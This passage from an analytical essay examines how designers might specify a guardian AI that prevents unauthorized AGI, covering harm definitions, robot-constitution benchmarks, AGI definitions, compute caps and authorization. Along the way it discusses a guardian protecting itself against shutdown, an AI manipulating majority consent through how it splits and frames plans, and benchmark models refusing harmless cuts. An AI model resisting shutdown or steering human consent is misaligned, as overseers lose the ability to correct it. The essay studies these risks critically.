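A dont-disturb condition works without any definition of harm, but only because the designer has already decided what would be harmful. It also needs a baseline, which is the state of the world when the command is given. If the condition is to keep files private, the agent must not expose any new ones, but it may leave public any file that was already public when it started.

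Weld and Etzioni also consider the second half of the First Law. Their commands could include a term specifying whose behavior is restricted. If that term were "everyone", the agent would try to stop anybody from violating a condition. They object that the agent doesn't know what other people are trying to do, so it might "tidy up" things they were still using. They also expect users to find this extremely annoying. And when the agent has incomplete information, it might refuse useful work and spend all its time checking for dangers it could prevent. That would be a malfunction in an office assistant, but a guardian's job is more or less to keep checking for such dangers.

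The method also assumes that the agent knows the complete initial state of the world, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has predictable effects. Weld and Etzioni present their work as an illustration of the issues and leave open how to relax these assumptions.

### Harm as a comparison

Other researchers keep the word and define it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, build on what they describe as the most widely accepted definition in philosophy, the counterfactual comparative account. It measures harm by comparing how well off a person is with how well off they would have been if the agent had not acted. Richens and his coauthors find it more natural to compare with a chosen default action, which need not be doing nothing. In a simple case with one person, the harm is

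h(a, y) = Σ P(y′ | a, y) × max{0, U(y′) − U(y)}.

Here *a* is what the agent did, *y* is the outcome, and the sum runs over every outcome *y′* that could have followed from the default action instead. P(y′ | a, y) is the probability that *y′* would have followed, given what actually happened. U measures how good an outcome is for the person. The "max" means only losses count, so a gain in one possible case can't cancel a loss in another.

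Suppose the care robot's owner wants to walk up a steep hill. On her own scale, an afternoon at home is worth 5, a walk without a fall is worth 10, and a walk with a fall is worth 2. The chance of a fall is 10 percent. The robot locks the door, so she stays at home. If the default is to leave the door alone, there is a 90 percent chance that the robot has deprived her of a good walk and a 10 percent chance that it has spared her a fall, so the harm is 0.9 × (10 − 5) + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5.

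Her daughter agrees about the risk of a fall and how bad it would be, but rates the walk at 5, the same as staying at home. On the daughter's scale, the robot has done no harm. The table gives the expected harm for each choice of action, default and scale.

| What the robot does | Default action | Expected harm, owner's scale | Expected harm, daughter's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locks the door | Leave it unlocked | 4.5 | 0 |
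| Leaves it unlocked | Leave it unlocked | 0 | 0 |
| Locks the door | Keep it locked | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves it unlocked | Keep it locked | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Designers must supply the formula with a scale of value and a default action. The default is easier to overlook. Its harm is always zero, however unpleasant it is, because the formula compares its outcome with itself. For example, if a robot's default is to keep old people indoors, the formula counts doing so as harmless.

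This also leaves the inaction clause unclear. Richens and his coauthors point out that allowing humanity to come to harm could mean causing harm by inaction or merely failing to provide a benefit. Which one it means depends on the choice of default.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, add a default level of well-being and ask what actually caused the outcome. On their definition, an event harms someone only if the person's outcome falls below the default. Suppose a man considers giving his neighbor some money and decides against it. Her well-being is 5, and it would have been 8 with the gift. If we compare her outcome with the one in which he gives her the money, he has harmed her by 3. If the default is 5, he hasn't harmed her, because she isn't below it. But if he had promised her the money, 8 might seem a fairer default.

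Beckers and his coauthors consider what caused a loss, which matters when the loss would have happened anyway. If a guardian burns down a laboratory a minute before lightning would have destroyed it, the owner ends up no worse off than without the guardian, so simply comparing the two outcomes shows no harm. Their definition can still count the fire as harmful, which most people would probably prefer. But someone must first choose the default level of well-being, and people who accept the definition can still disagree about that choice.

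### The laws as a robot constitution

In 2009, some roboticists said they couldn't build the Three Laws into a robot because the laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Language models have largely removed this obstacle. A developer can now paste the laws into a model's instructions and ask whether a proposed action violates them.

In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced a test called the ASIMOV Benchmark. They had a model edit ordinary photographs of homes and offices to add something dangerous, such as a chainsaw or a small child, then write good and bad instructions for a robot in each scene. They generated more cases from American hospitals' injury reports, ethical dilemmas and science fiction. People labeled 1,140 of the instructions as desirable or undesirable. The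 researchers then gave Gemini 1.5 Pro different "constitutions", or sets of rules in plain language, and measured how often its answers matched the human labels.

They ran each test in two modes. In the normal mode, the model used its ordinary judgment. In the adversary mode, they told it to treat good as bad and bad as good, while still strictly following any constitution it had.

| Text given to the model | Length in characters | Match, normal | Match, values flipped | Average |
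|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constitution | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Three Laws after ten amendments | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| Best generated constitution | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

With its ordinary judgment, the model did about as well without the laws as with them, and a constitution about 800 times longer improved on the laws by less than 3 points. Most of the judgment evidently came from the model. When the model's values were flipped, agreement fell by 20 points under the Three Laws and by about 7 under the long constitution. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that short, general constitutions depend heavily on the goodness of the model applying them. A model can follow a rule such as "do not exit the fenced area" without any idea of goodness, so flipping its values should hardly affect its compliance.

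The row without a constitution is at a disadvantage in these figures because the researchers had to ask whether an instruction was desirable, which they consider more ambiguous than asking whether it violates a text. The labels also record what people want, which isn't always what a law requires. If the First Law permits something foolish and the model correctly reports no violation, the benchmark marks the answer wrong. Telling a model to swap good and bad is also a crude imitation of a machine that really has different values.

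Amending the laws made them worse on this test, although it improved many of the generated constitutions. In the amendment procedure, a language model imagines a case where a rule fails and then revises the rule. For example, a robot that strictly followed the First Law might refuse to perform life-saving surgery, because surgery injures the patient. Under the amended law, the robot must minimize harm instead. It seems plausible that such amendments do badly in the adversary mode because they require more judgment from the reader, who must, for example, compare harms in order to minimize them.

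A companion study, *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025), fits this explanation. A model recalled 824 works, mostly science fiction, and turned their key decisions into questions. On the questions that people labeled, the Three Laws matched the human answers 91.0 percent of the time in the normal mode and 70.9 percent in the adversary mode, averaging 81.0 percent. After one amendment, the normal score rose to 95.8 percent but the adversary score fell to 45.0 percent. A version with four laws, presumably including the Zeroth, averaged 81.7 percent.

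The study had only three raters, and these scores cover only the 189 answers on which they all agreed. Using only those answers is a reasonable way to get reliable labels, but it removes the cases where people's values differ, which matter most here.

In a live demonstration of the ASIMOV work, researchers pointed a camera at a table and asked a model whether a cut would violate a generated constitution. The model correctly refused to let a knife near a hand, citing a rule against harming living things. It cited the same rule when it refused to let anyone cut an egg. The researchers decline to call that refusal a failure, since people disagree about whether using animals for food is wrong. The model also objected to cutting a banana because it thought the banana was fragile, which was clearly a mistake.

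The successors to the benchmark have moved toward narrower rules. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues tested models on a second version in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025). This version includes limits such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg". Three leading models of the time identified the most likely injury in written scenarios with an average accuracy of 92.3 percent. But when models had to point to objects in a picture that a robot could safely handle, they broke the stated limits in 38.6 to 75 percent of cases. Applying a weight limit takes hardly any value judgment, so these are failures to follow a well-specified rule. Even when a rule is precise enough to remove the value judgment, a model can fail to recognize what the rule covers, though a superintelligence would presumably do better than the models of 2025.

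Google DeepMind's newest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, measures among other things whether a robot's reasoning model asks for human help when it is uncertain, according to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026). This makes sense for a warehouse robot, where a supervisor can settle the doubtful cases. If a guardian's designers wanted the same, they would have to decide in advance whom it should ask.

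### What a narrower rule would avoid

Not all of this should count against a guardian. Bostrom suspects that Asimov designed the laws to fail in interesting ways because he needed plots. *Superintelligence 14*, from the same series of reading-group guides as the one on genies and sovereigns, adds that such examples show only that a few people can't produce a watertight specification by spending a small part of their time on it. It asks what a thousand researchers might achieve in a decade. The stories show that a rule can be read badly, but not how likely a machine is to read it that way. The language models mostly read the laws much as people would.

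"Prevent unauthorized AGI" is also narrower than the First Law, because it covers one kind of event rather than every kind of harm to every human being. A guardian can see that somebody is building an AGI without knowing whether disappointment is harm, and it can ignore Bostrom's sadist and the ugly buildings. The narrower scope avoids much of the difficulty, since most of what makes "harm" so hard to define is the variety of things that can be bad for people. A guardian with only one rule also can't get stuck between two rules, as Speedy did.

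Designers who leave harm out of the prohibition still need an account of it to limit the guardian's methods. If the guardian has to stop a laboratory, for example, they will want it to avoid hurting people needlessly. Tegmark's Gatekeeper has such a limit in its instruction to interfere as little as necessary. The designers could use a list of conditions in the style of Weld and Etzioni, such as "nobody dies", which would be far easier to write than a complete definition of harm. But the guardian would then be free to do anything the list didn't rule out. A condition that nobody dies, for instance, would still let it discreetly erase a scientist's memories.

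Bostrom's question about probability applies equally to the narrow rule. A guardian that minimizes the chance of an unauthorized AGI can always do a little more, for instance by seizing another thousand computers to cut the chance from one in a million to one in two million. Restricting the rule to one kind of event doesn't help, because the chance of that event is hardly ever exactly zero.

*Superintelligence 14* summarizes an argument that limited goals are easier to specify. Bostrom's term "domesticity" means limiting what an AI wants to interfere with. A domestic AI deals with a simpler world, so its designers have fewer situations to think about. A commenter on the guide is surprised by this, since Bostrom had argued earlier in the book that even the goal of making exactly ten paperclips could lead an AI to fill the universe with computing equipment. The argument for domesticity wouldn't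 apply to a guardian anyway, because a guardian has to watch everyone.

George Ten's problem also remains, because applying the word "unauthorized" requires deciding whose permission counts. The Solarian definition of a human being doesn't matter much to a ban on AGI, but it would matter to a ban on weapons that kill very large numbers of people, because the guardian would have to know who is a person to work out how many people a weapon could kill.

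A single prohibition is in one respect worse than Asimov's three laws, which require robots to obey people unless this leads to harm and to put their own survival last. A guardian with only one rule has neither duty. It can't prevent anything after someone switches it off, so protecting itself becomes part of its job, much as Asimov's Machines came to regard their own survival as necessary for humanity. The designers could add a duty to accept shutdown, but they would have to decide who may order it and whether the guardian must still obey if an unauthorized AGI is nearly finished.

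The narrower rule also uses newer words, and hardly any court has had to decide whether something is an AGI. Courts have argued about injury and negligence for centuries, though, so a machine that studied their decisions would at least learn how people have settled many doubtful cases.

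## What would the guardian have to count as AGI?

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI launched its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that "it's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era." *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report in The New Stack in which Brockman also calls AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept." He could leave the term vague because it no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, but a guardian enforcing "prevent unauthorized AGI" would have had to decide whether to shut the model down.

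### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Much of the argument concerned ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra's score depended heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. It scored 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness, which also keeps the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next. At a medium reasoning setting, the scores were lower, at 38.6 and 98.4 percent.

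ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of the game levels. But the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI." Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* attributes this to the games being closed and deterministic, unlike the real world. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) agrees in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, where he calls the result impressive but expects many problems with open-ended tasks. Live Science adds that Astra did no better than its predecessor on an index of general reasoning compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

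So the two sides could accept both scores and still disagree about the label. If a guardian's rule had drawn the line at 90 percent on ARC-AGI-3, the choice of harness would have determined whether Astra counted as AGI. The same problem had come up in July, when OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent in the official setup and 38.3 percent in OpenAI's own. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet responded that general-purpose settings open to every customer are fair, while a harness custom-made for the benchmark is not. This is a sensible way to compare products, but a guardian would need a different criterion, because somebody planning to misuse a model can write whatever harness they like.

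The debate has since moved on without being resolved. In late October, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had reported no result for Astra on GDPval, a test of paid professional work, so it was unclear whether the model met the company's own definition of AGI. On November 30, OpenAI proposed shared limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* says the company wants to base the thresholds largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but it depends on which text the model has to predict.

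### Definitions by ability

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ..." a definition quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. This covers a machine that could replace most of the workforce, but not one that designs weapons better than anyone and is mediocre at most jobs. It also leaves out unpaid work. The cut-off moves too, because when machines make a kind of work cheap, that work becomes a smaller share of the economy and whatever people still do better becomes a larger one. A system could therefore stay just short of "most" for a long time while taking over one occupation after another.

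OpenAI's contract with Microsoft reportedly used a cruder test. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) cites leaked documents that defined AGI as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion. Under this definition, an AI that its developer gave away would not count as AGI, however capable it was.

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaces a single threshold with a scale that grades systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. A "competent" AGI does as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, an "expert" one matches the 90th percentile, and a "virtuoso" the 99th. The paper treats autonomy separately, as a matter of how people use the system. The scale describes progress well, but it doesn't set the level at which a prohibition should begin, so whoever writes the guardian's rule has to choose one.

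*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It tests ten broad abilities from a psychological theory of human intelligence, including mathematics, memory and the processing of sound, and gives each one 10 percent of the score. GPT-4 got 27 percent and GPT-5 a little under 60. This test is much more definite than the Charter, and its breadth helps expose gaps. But a guardian that waited for a score of 100 percent would leave alone an AI that was superhuman at strategy but couldn't process sound.

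Anthony Aguirre, to whom Tegmark credits the idea of the Gatekeeper, objects to "human level" altogether because people differ enormously at any given task, and an AI can be far above them in one respect and far below in another. He defines AGI as combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. "Full" AGI matches or exceeds the best humans in all three. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a chatbot that only answers questions may be general but passive, so neither counts as AGI.

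Aguirre picked these properties because he thinks the most acute risks arise where they overlap. He admits that the boundary is unclear, because pushing one property very hard tends to increase the others. He doesn't expect his definition of AGI to cover everything he considers dangerous. For example, he thinks an expert virology AI should probably get extra scrutiny even if it is narrow and passive. He would leave the gray areas to regulators, courts and developers' own safety cases, but the bare prohibition provides none of these.

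Definitions by ability are also hard to apply in advance, because a developer can't test a system that doesn't exist yet. A guardian that waits for test results is too late to prevent the system from being built. It might be able to predict the results from the design, but today's researchers can't do this reliably.

### Limits on training compute

A limit on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to make a model, can apply in advance. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The presumption gives the developer extra duties but doesn't ban the model, and the developer can contest it.

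Proposed treaties go further. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) drafts a worldwide moratorium, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes how controls on chips could block training runs above a critical size. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

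A limit of 10²⁴ operations is low. Training DeepSeek-R1, an openly available Chinese model that millions of people have used without disaster, took about four times as many. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses and argue for setting them low, because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model and a limit that is too high would be far worse than one that is too low.

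Aguirre proposes a cap of 10²⁷, a thousand times higher and more compute than had been used to train any system when he wrote. He would also limit running systems to 10²⁰ operations per second. He mainly wants the cap to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, and he says a compute limit probably won't prevent AGI unless it is quite low. He describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk.

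A compute limit is easy to apply, but a huge model that only forecasts the weather could exceed it, while a small model with a clever design could stay below it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, presents thresholds as an "initial filter" for finding models that may pose a high risk. Somebody still has to examine the models that the filter catches, so the guardian would need another definition of AGI to judge them.

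### How a compute limit decays

A fixed limit also becomes more permissive every year, because researchers find ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor *r* each year, a model that takes *C* operations today will take

C / rᵗ

operations after *t* years. At *r* = 3, what takes 10²⁵ operations today takes about 4 × 10²² after five years. At *r* = 6 it takes about 1.3 × 10²¹.

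Estimates of *r* vary a lot. Scher and colleagues use a figure of 3 from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024), which found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves about every 8 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The ends of this interval correspond to yearly factors of about 5.3 and 1.8. Aguirre cites a factor of 2.5 for image recognition. The last column below applies these rates to the draft agreement to show how long it takes for a run that was just large enough to be illegal to shrink to a size that nobody monitors.

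| Yearly factor | Compute after five years, starting from 10²⁵ | Years for a run to shrink from 10²⁴ to 10²² |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 5.3 × 10²³ | 7.8 |
| 2.5 | 1.0 × 10²³ | 5.0 |
| 3 | 4.1 × 10²² | 4.2 |
| 5.3 | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 2.8 |
| 6 | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 2.6 |

The same effect applies to the private clusters the agreement allows. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so 16 of them at full speed would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, then after five years the same 16 chips could produce an equally capable model in about three days.

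Progress needn't be this smooth. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the required compute by a factor of 7.2 on its own. They also worry that a very different approach to AI might need far less computing from the start. For these reasons their agreement also bans research that would make training more efficient, though they say restricting research is normally a bad idea. If the research continued, inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable.

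### Cases the definitions weren't written for

Most of these definitions assume a single machine that somebody builds and then tests. The table applies three of them to cases that don't fit the assumption.

| Case | Does it match a well-educated adult? | Is it highly autonomous, general and intelligent? | Did training take over 10²⁴ operations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand modest agents working as a team | Not one at a time | Possibly, as a team | Not if each agent stays below the limit |
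| A brain emulation | Yes | Not fully, unless it copies an extraordinary person | No, since nobody trained it |
| A person with a powerful implant | Yes | Possibly | Probably not |
| A backup copy of the guardian | Yes | Yes | Copying takes no training |

Aguirre recommends something like the team. In *Engineering the future*, an online chapter of Keep The Future Human, he suggests combining components that are each far from AGI into a general, highly capable system that people can still understand and control. A guardian that judged the whole system by its abilities might destroy what he proposes as a safe alternative. If it judged the components separately, it would spare his system but also ignore a team that nobody controlled.

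A brain emulation is a hypothetical program that reproduces a particular person's brain in enough detail to think as that person does. It would pass any test of human ability, so a guardian that used such a test to identify AGI would have to prevent the emulation or shut it down. If the emulation is a person, shutting it down may be killing someone, so deciding whether it counts as "artificial" requires a moral judgment as well as a definition.

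The benchmark also depends on whether enhanced humans count as human. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* says the limits OpenAI proposed in November could rise as human capabilities advance. If people with implants count, each improvement to their implants would allow a smarter AI. If they don't, the rule has to specify how much of a person can be machine before that person no longer counts.

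The guardian is an AGI, and it would probably keep backups in case a data center burned down. Banning those copies would leave it fragile, but exempting them would let it make a million more, each slightly modified for a different job. Tegmark's Gatekeeper has a similar problem. It must prevent another superintelligence while repeatedly improving itself, so somebody has to decide when a new version is still the same Gatekeeper.

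### When the concepts change

Designers could decide all these cases in advance and still have trouble later. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc considers an agent whose goal refers to things in its own model of the world. If the agent adopts a better model that doesn't contain those things, its goal no longer refers to anything. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. One remedy he explores is to look for a translation between the two models that makes their predictions for each action nearly match. The agent can then value each new state according to the old states it corresponds to.

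Suppose a guardian starts with a model in which AIs are separate programs that companies train once and then use. Thirty years later, the world is full of programs that learn continuously, share parts, and regularly split and merge. The old term "an AGI" might now translate to the whole network, to any group of cooperating programs, or to nothing. If all three translations fit the guardian's predictions equally well, the remedy gives no way to choose between them. Yet the first might require destroying a network that everyone depends on, and the third would end the prohibition.

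Less dramatic changes can cause similar trouble. Stuart Armstrong (2021) uses the term "model splintering" for cases where features that used to occur together no longer do, so a concept built on them becomes ambiguous. This has already happened a little with training compute, which was a better guide to a model's ability when finished models answered immediately. OpenAI's o-series models, beginning with o1 in 2024, get better results by doing much more computing for each answer, and Aguirre estimates that o3 spent 10²¹ to 10²² operations on a single puzzle from an earlier ARC benchmark. *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that experts now disagree about whether a threshold should also count computing done after the initial training, including during use.

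The Astra dispute involved a similar split. "The model" used to describe clearly enough what a benchmark tested. But once a model's score depends on how much of its own reasoning it can keep, people have to decide whether the memory is part of the model or its surroundings.

### How much of the definition is convention?

Some of these choices are conventions. For example, chips can do arithmetic at different levels of precision, and Aguirre suggests counting everything in 16-bit operations. Another unit would work equally well as long as the limit changed with it.

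Other disagreements come from ignorance. Much of the thousandfold gap between Aguirre's cap and the draft agreement's might disappear if everyone knew exactly how much training makes a model dangerous, which a superintelligent guardian could perhaps find out.

But suppose three people know everything about a new system, including that it will put many accountants out of work, that it will never act without instructions, and that it could help a skilled biologist design a virus. The first, who worries mainly about jobs, has a reason to use the Charter's definition. The second, who worries mainly about losing control, has a reason to use Aguirre's. The third, who worries mainly about epidemics, would ban the system whether or not it is general. They disagree about which dangers matter enough to justify a ban, so by the test used earlier for "loud" and "dangerous", the definition depends on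 a value judgment. It also depends on how much they value the benefits, because the definition determines which useful systems people lose.

### Is a crude definition good enough?

A designer could accept all this and still choose a crude limit. An AI that kills everyone is so much worse than a delay in getting useful AI that avoiding it justifies banning many harmless systems. If the limit is well below anything that might qualify as AGI, nobody has to settle what AGI is, and the guardian only has to count operations. People make the judgment once, publicly, when they choose the number.

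Aguirre argues that people "may lose surprisingly little" without AGI, since narrow systems already do superhuman work in areas such as scientific modeling, and doctors and scientists could use better tools of this kind. He concedes that cures would take longer and calls this "a real cost." But he says almost everyone will still get the benefits if people wait until they can build AGI safely.

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose a crude ban delays medical advances by ten years, and those advances would have prevented one death in twenty. Both of these figures are invented for a rough calculation, and together they imply 30 million deaths from the delay. With 8 billion people alive, the ban breaks even if it cuts the chance of everyone dying by about 0.4 percentage points. Scher and colleagues say many experts put the risk of extinction from AI at around 10 percent, so on these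 numbers even a very crude ban looks worthwhile. Counting future generations would strengthen the case.

This calculation compares a crude ban with no ban, but the designers would be choosing between a crude ban and a more careful one. If a careful definition prevented nearly all of the same risk and allowed most of the medicine, millions more people might die under the crude ban for very little added safety. The argument from waiting also holds only if the wait ends. Scher and colleagues intend their agreement to last only until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, and governments could amend it. A guardian given only a numerical limit would enforce it forever, unless its designers had also specified who could make an exception.

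The limit in the draft agreement would prohibit some useful scientific models. ESM3, a protein-design model that EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took slightly more than 10²⁴ operations to train, which is over the limit for a new model. The draft includes exceptions for safe, application-specific AI to avoid such losses. But a tool that designs helpful proteins may also help someone design harmful ones, so deciding whether it is safe requires the kind of judgment that the numerical limit was meant to avoid.

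A crude limit also becomes less strict over time. At a yearly factor of 3, one that starts a thousand times too strict is about right after a little over six years and too loose after that. The guardian could prevent this by freezing research, but then it would have to decide which mathematics and computer science to forbid. It could instead lower the limit each year, but to decide how far, it would need to know which abilities the limit was meant to prevent.

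## Who could authorize an AGI?

Even if the designers have settled what counts as an AGI, the guardian still has to know which AGI projects may go ahead. The word "unauthorized" refers to somebody's permission without specifying whose. A sign reading "no unauthorized vehicles" works outside a hospital because everyone knows who runs the hospital, and a court could settle the matter if they didn't. Nobody is in charge of the world's AI research in the same way.

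The designers could avoid having to decide who can authorize an AGI by banning all of them. Tegmark's Gatekeeper has to stop every rival superintelligence, so it never has to check whether one is authorized. But its ban can never end, even if people work out how to build a safe AGI. Goertzel wants a nanny mainly to buy time, and anyone who shares that aim has to give the guardian some way to recognize when the ban should end.

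### Builders, governments and treaty bodies

The simplest authority would be the team that builds the guardian. The builders could keep a secret cryptographic key, and the guardian would allow any project whose plans they had signed with it. Checking a signature is arithmetic, so it involves no value judgment, but a valid signature shows only that somebody used the key.

Goertzel discusses the fear that a nanny's developers would secretly program it to obey only them. He replies that they would have good reason not to, since people who suspected this would likely capture and torture them for the password. But developers who openly held a key would be in at least as much danger. The designers would have to decide whether a signature obtained by torturing the keyholder counts. They would also have to decide milder cases, such as a keyholder whose employer threatened to fire her, or one who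 accepted a billion dollars.

If the designers name a government instead, they have to specify what makes a later government the same one. From 1949 to 1971, the government in Taipei held China's seat at the United Nations while the government in Beijing ruled the mainland. People could agree about who controlled which territory and still disagree about which government was China's. A guardian that needed China's permission in 1960 would have had to decide whether legitimacy comes from control of a country or from recognition by other countries.

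Coups raise the same difficulty. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) point out that an aspiring dictator currently needs the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials, who may refuse. A guardian that obeys whoever holds the capital would not refuse. It would also make a coup far more rewarding, because the winner would also gain the power to authorize an AGI.

Telling the guardian to accept only a government that took power lawfully would also give odd results. The United States Constitution took effect once nine states had ratified it, although the earlier Articles of Confederation required every state to agree to any change. A guardian following this rule would have rejected George Washington when he took office in 1789.

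A treaty body would spread the authority among many countries, so that no single coup could capture it. But if it requires unanimity, it may never authorize anything. If 190 countries decided independently and each was 98 percent likely to agree, the chance that all of them would agree is only about 2 percent. If a bare majority is enough, nearly half the members may have to live with an AGI they consider reckless. Iceland would have as much say as India if votes were counted by country, but almost none if they were counted by population. The voting rule is more than a convention because it determines who can impose a risk on whom.

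### The consent of a strong majority

Goertzel's AI nanny should be very reluctant to do anything that a strong majority of humanity would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. A guardian could apply the same test to AGI projects, blocking any that a strong majority would oppose. In a comment on Althaus's 2011 post, jimrandomh objected that whether people oppose an action depends less on the action itself than on its presentation and other subtle factors an AI could manipulate.

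One of his loopholes is that an AI could split a highly objectionable action into pieces that look innocent. In an invented example, humanity consists of three groups of equal size, and each of a plan's three parts benefits two groups a little and hurts the other group more.

| | Effect on group 1 | Effect on group 2 | Effect on group 3 | Who opposes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part A | −3 | +1 | +1 | One third |
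| Part B | +1 | −3 | +1 | One third |
| Part C | +1 | +1 | −3 | One third |
| Whole plan | −1 | −1 | −1 | Everyone |

If the AI presents the parts of the plan separately, a two-thirds majority accepts each one, and the AI carries out a plan that everybody would have rejected as a whole. The clause forbids "actions" without defining where one action ends and the next begins. The AI can't solve this by always presenting everything together, since then everything it ever does would be one action. It has to decide which steps belong together, and that depends on which consequences people ought to weigh against each other.

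Another loophole concerns actions too complex for people to understand. The AI would have to summarize them, and two accurate summaries of the same action can lead people to opposite decisions. "A machine that would cure most cancers" and "a machine that nobody could switch off" might describe the same project. A fair summary includes the facts that matter, so the AI would need to know what people care about.

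Jimrandomh also thought a majority would probably come to trust the AI so much that they wouldn't object to anything. That trust might be deserved, but the clause would no longer restrain the AI, because people would be judging its reputation instead of its plans.

These objections are most serious if the AI is looking for a way around the clause. A guardian that wanted to know what people thought could describe a project in several ways, whole and in parts, and allow it only if it passed under every description. Since almost any project sounds bad under some accurate description, this test would block many projects. That may be acceptable for permission to build an AGI, where a refusal mostly causes delay. The test would be much less practical for a nanny that also has to end disease. The designers would still have to choose which descriptions count as fair.

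### Corrections and the handover

The nanny must also listen with an open mind when thoughtful people suggest that it has misread its goals. A similar clause could let people correct a guardian that recognized the wrong authority. Jimrandomh thought the nanny's clause sounded like "a destabilizing factor and a security hole", because it is very hard to be open to good corrections without also being open to bad ones.

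Suppose a guardian is about to shut down a brain emulation, and a philosopher tells it that an emulation is a person and not an AGI. Then the director of a laboratory tells it that his new system is only a very good assistant and not an AGI. Both people are intelligent and thoughtful, and both want a narrower reading of the ban. To accept one suggestion and reject the other, the guardian already needs some idea of which reading is better, which is what it was hoping to learn from them.

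Correction is still possible. People often recognize a good argument that they couldn't have thought of themselves, and courts of appeal correct mistakes without knowing the right answer in advance. A guardian could, for instance, require every correction to survive a year of public criticism, though the designers would then be relying on the critics. Jimrandomh suggested accepting corrections only from a trustworthy set of exceptionally good thinkers, if they could keep their sanity and values despite extensive aging. The designers would have to choose those thinkers and decide who could replace one whose values had changed.

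The 200-year handover also depends on authorization. Carl Shulman suggested reconciling it with the ban on threatening technologies by blocking only unauthorized work, but this succeeds only if someone can authorize research on a successor. Suppose several teams want to test prototypes in year 150. If the nanny forbids every prototype that might threaten it, there will be no tested successor in year 200. If it allows some, it needs to know whose approval to look for.

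The handover clause also requires only that the successor be more intelligent, so a cruel AI could qualify as easily as a kind one. Goertzel suggests that if people had to launch the nanny a second time, they could give it "a different, more sophisticated condition for ceding control." To write a condition that reliably distinguished good successors from bad ones, people would need much of the knowledge required to build a Friendly AI.

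If people leave the decision until the time comes, they may keep postponing it. Richard Kennaway, another commenter on Althaus's post, compared the nanny to Britain's income tax, which Robert Peel introduced as a temporary measure in 1842. The tax expires every year, and Parliament renews it each time.

### Replacing a judgment with a fact

The strongest argument for authorization is that it spares the guardian the hardest part of the problem, which is judging whether a proposed AGI would be good for people. That judgment would require something close to a full account of human values, whereas checking for authorization only requires finding out whether a particular institution agreed. A building inspector can similarly check whether a house has planning permission without judging its architecture. The institution's members still have to judge whether the AGI would be good, but they are human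 and already have human values.

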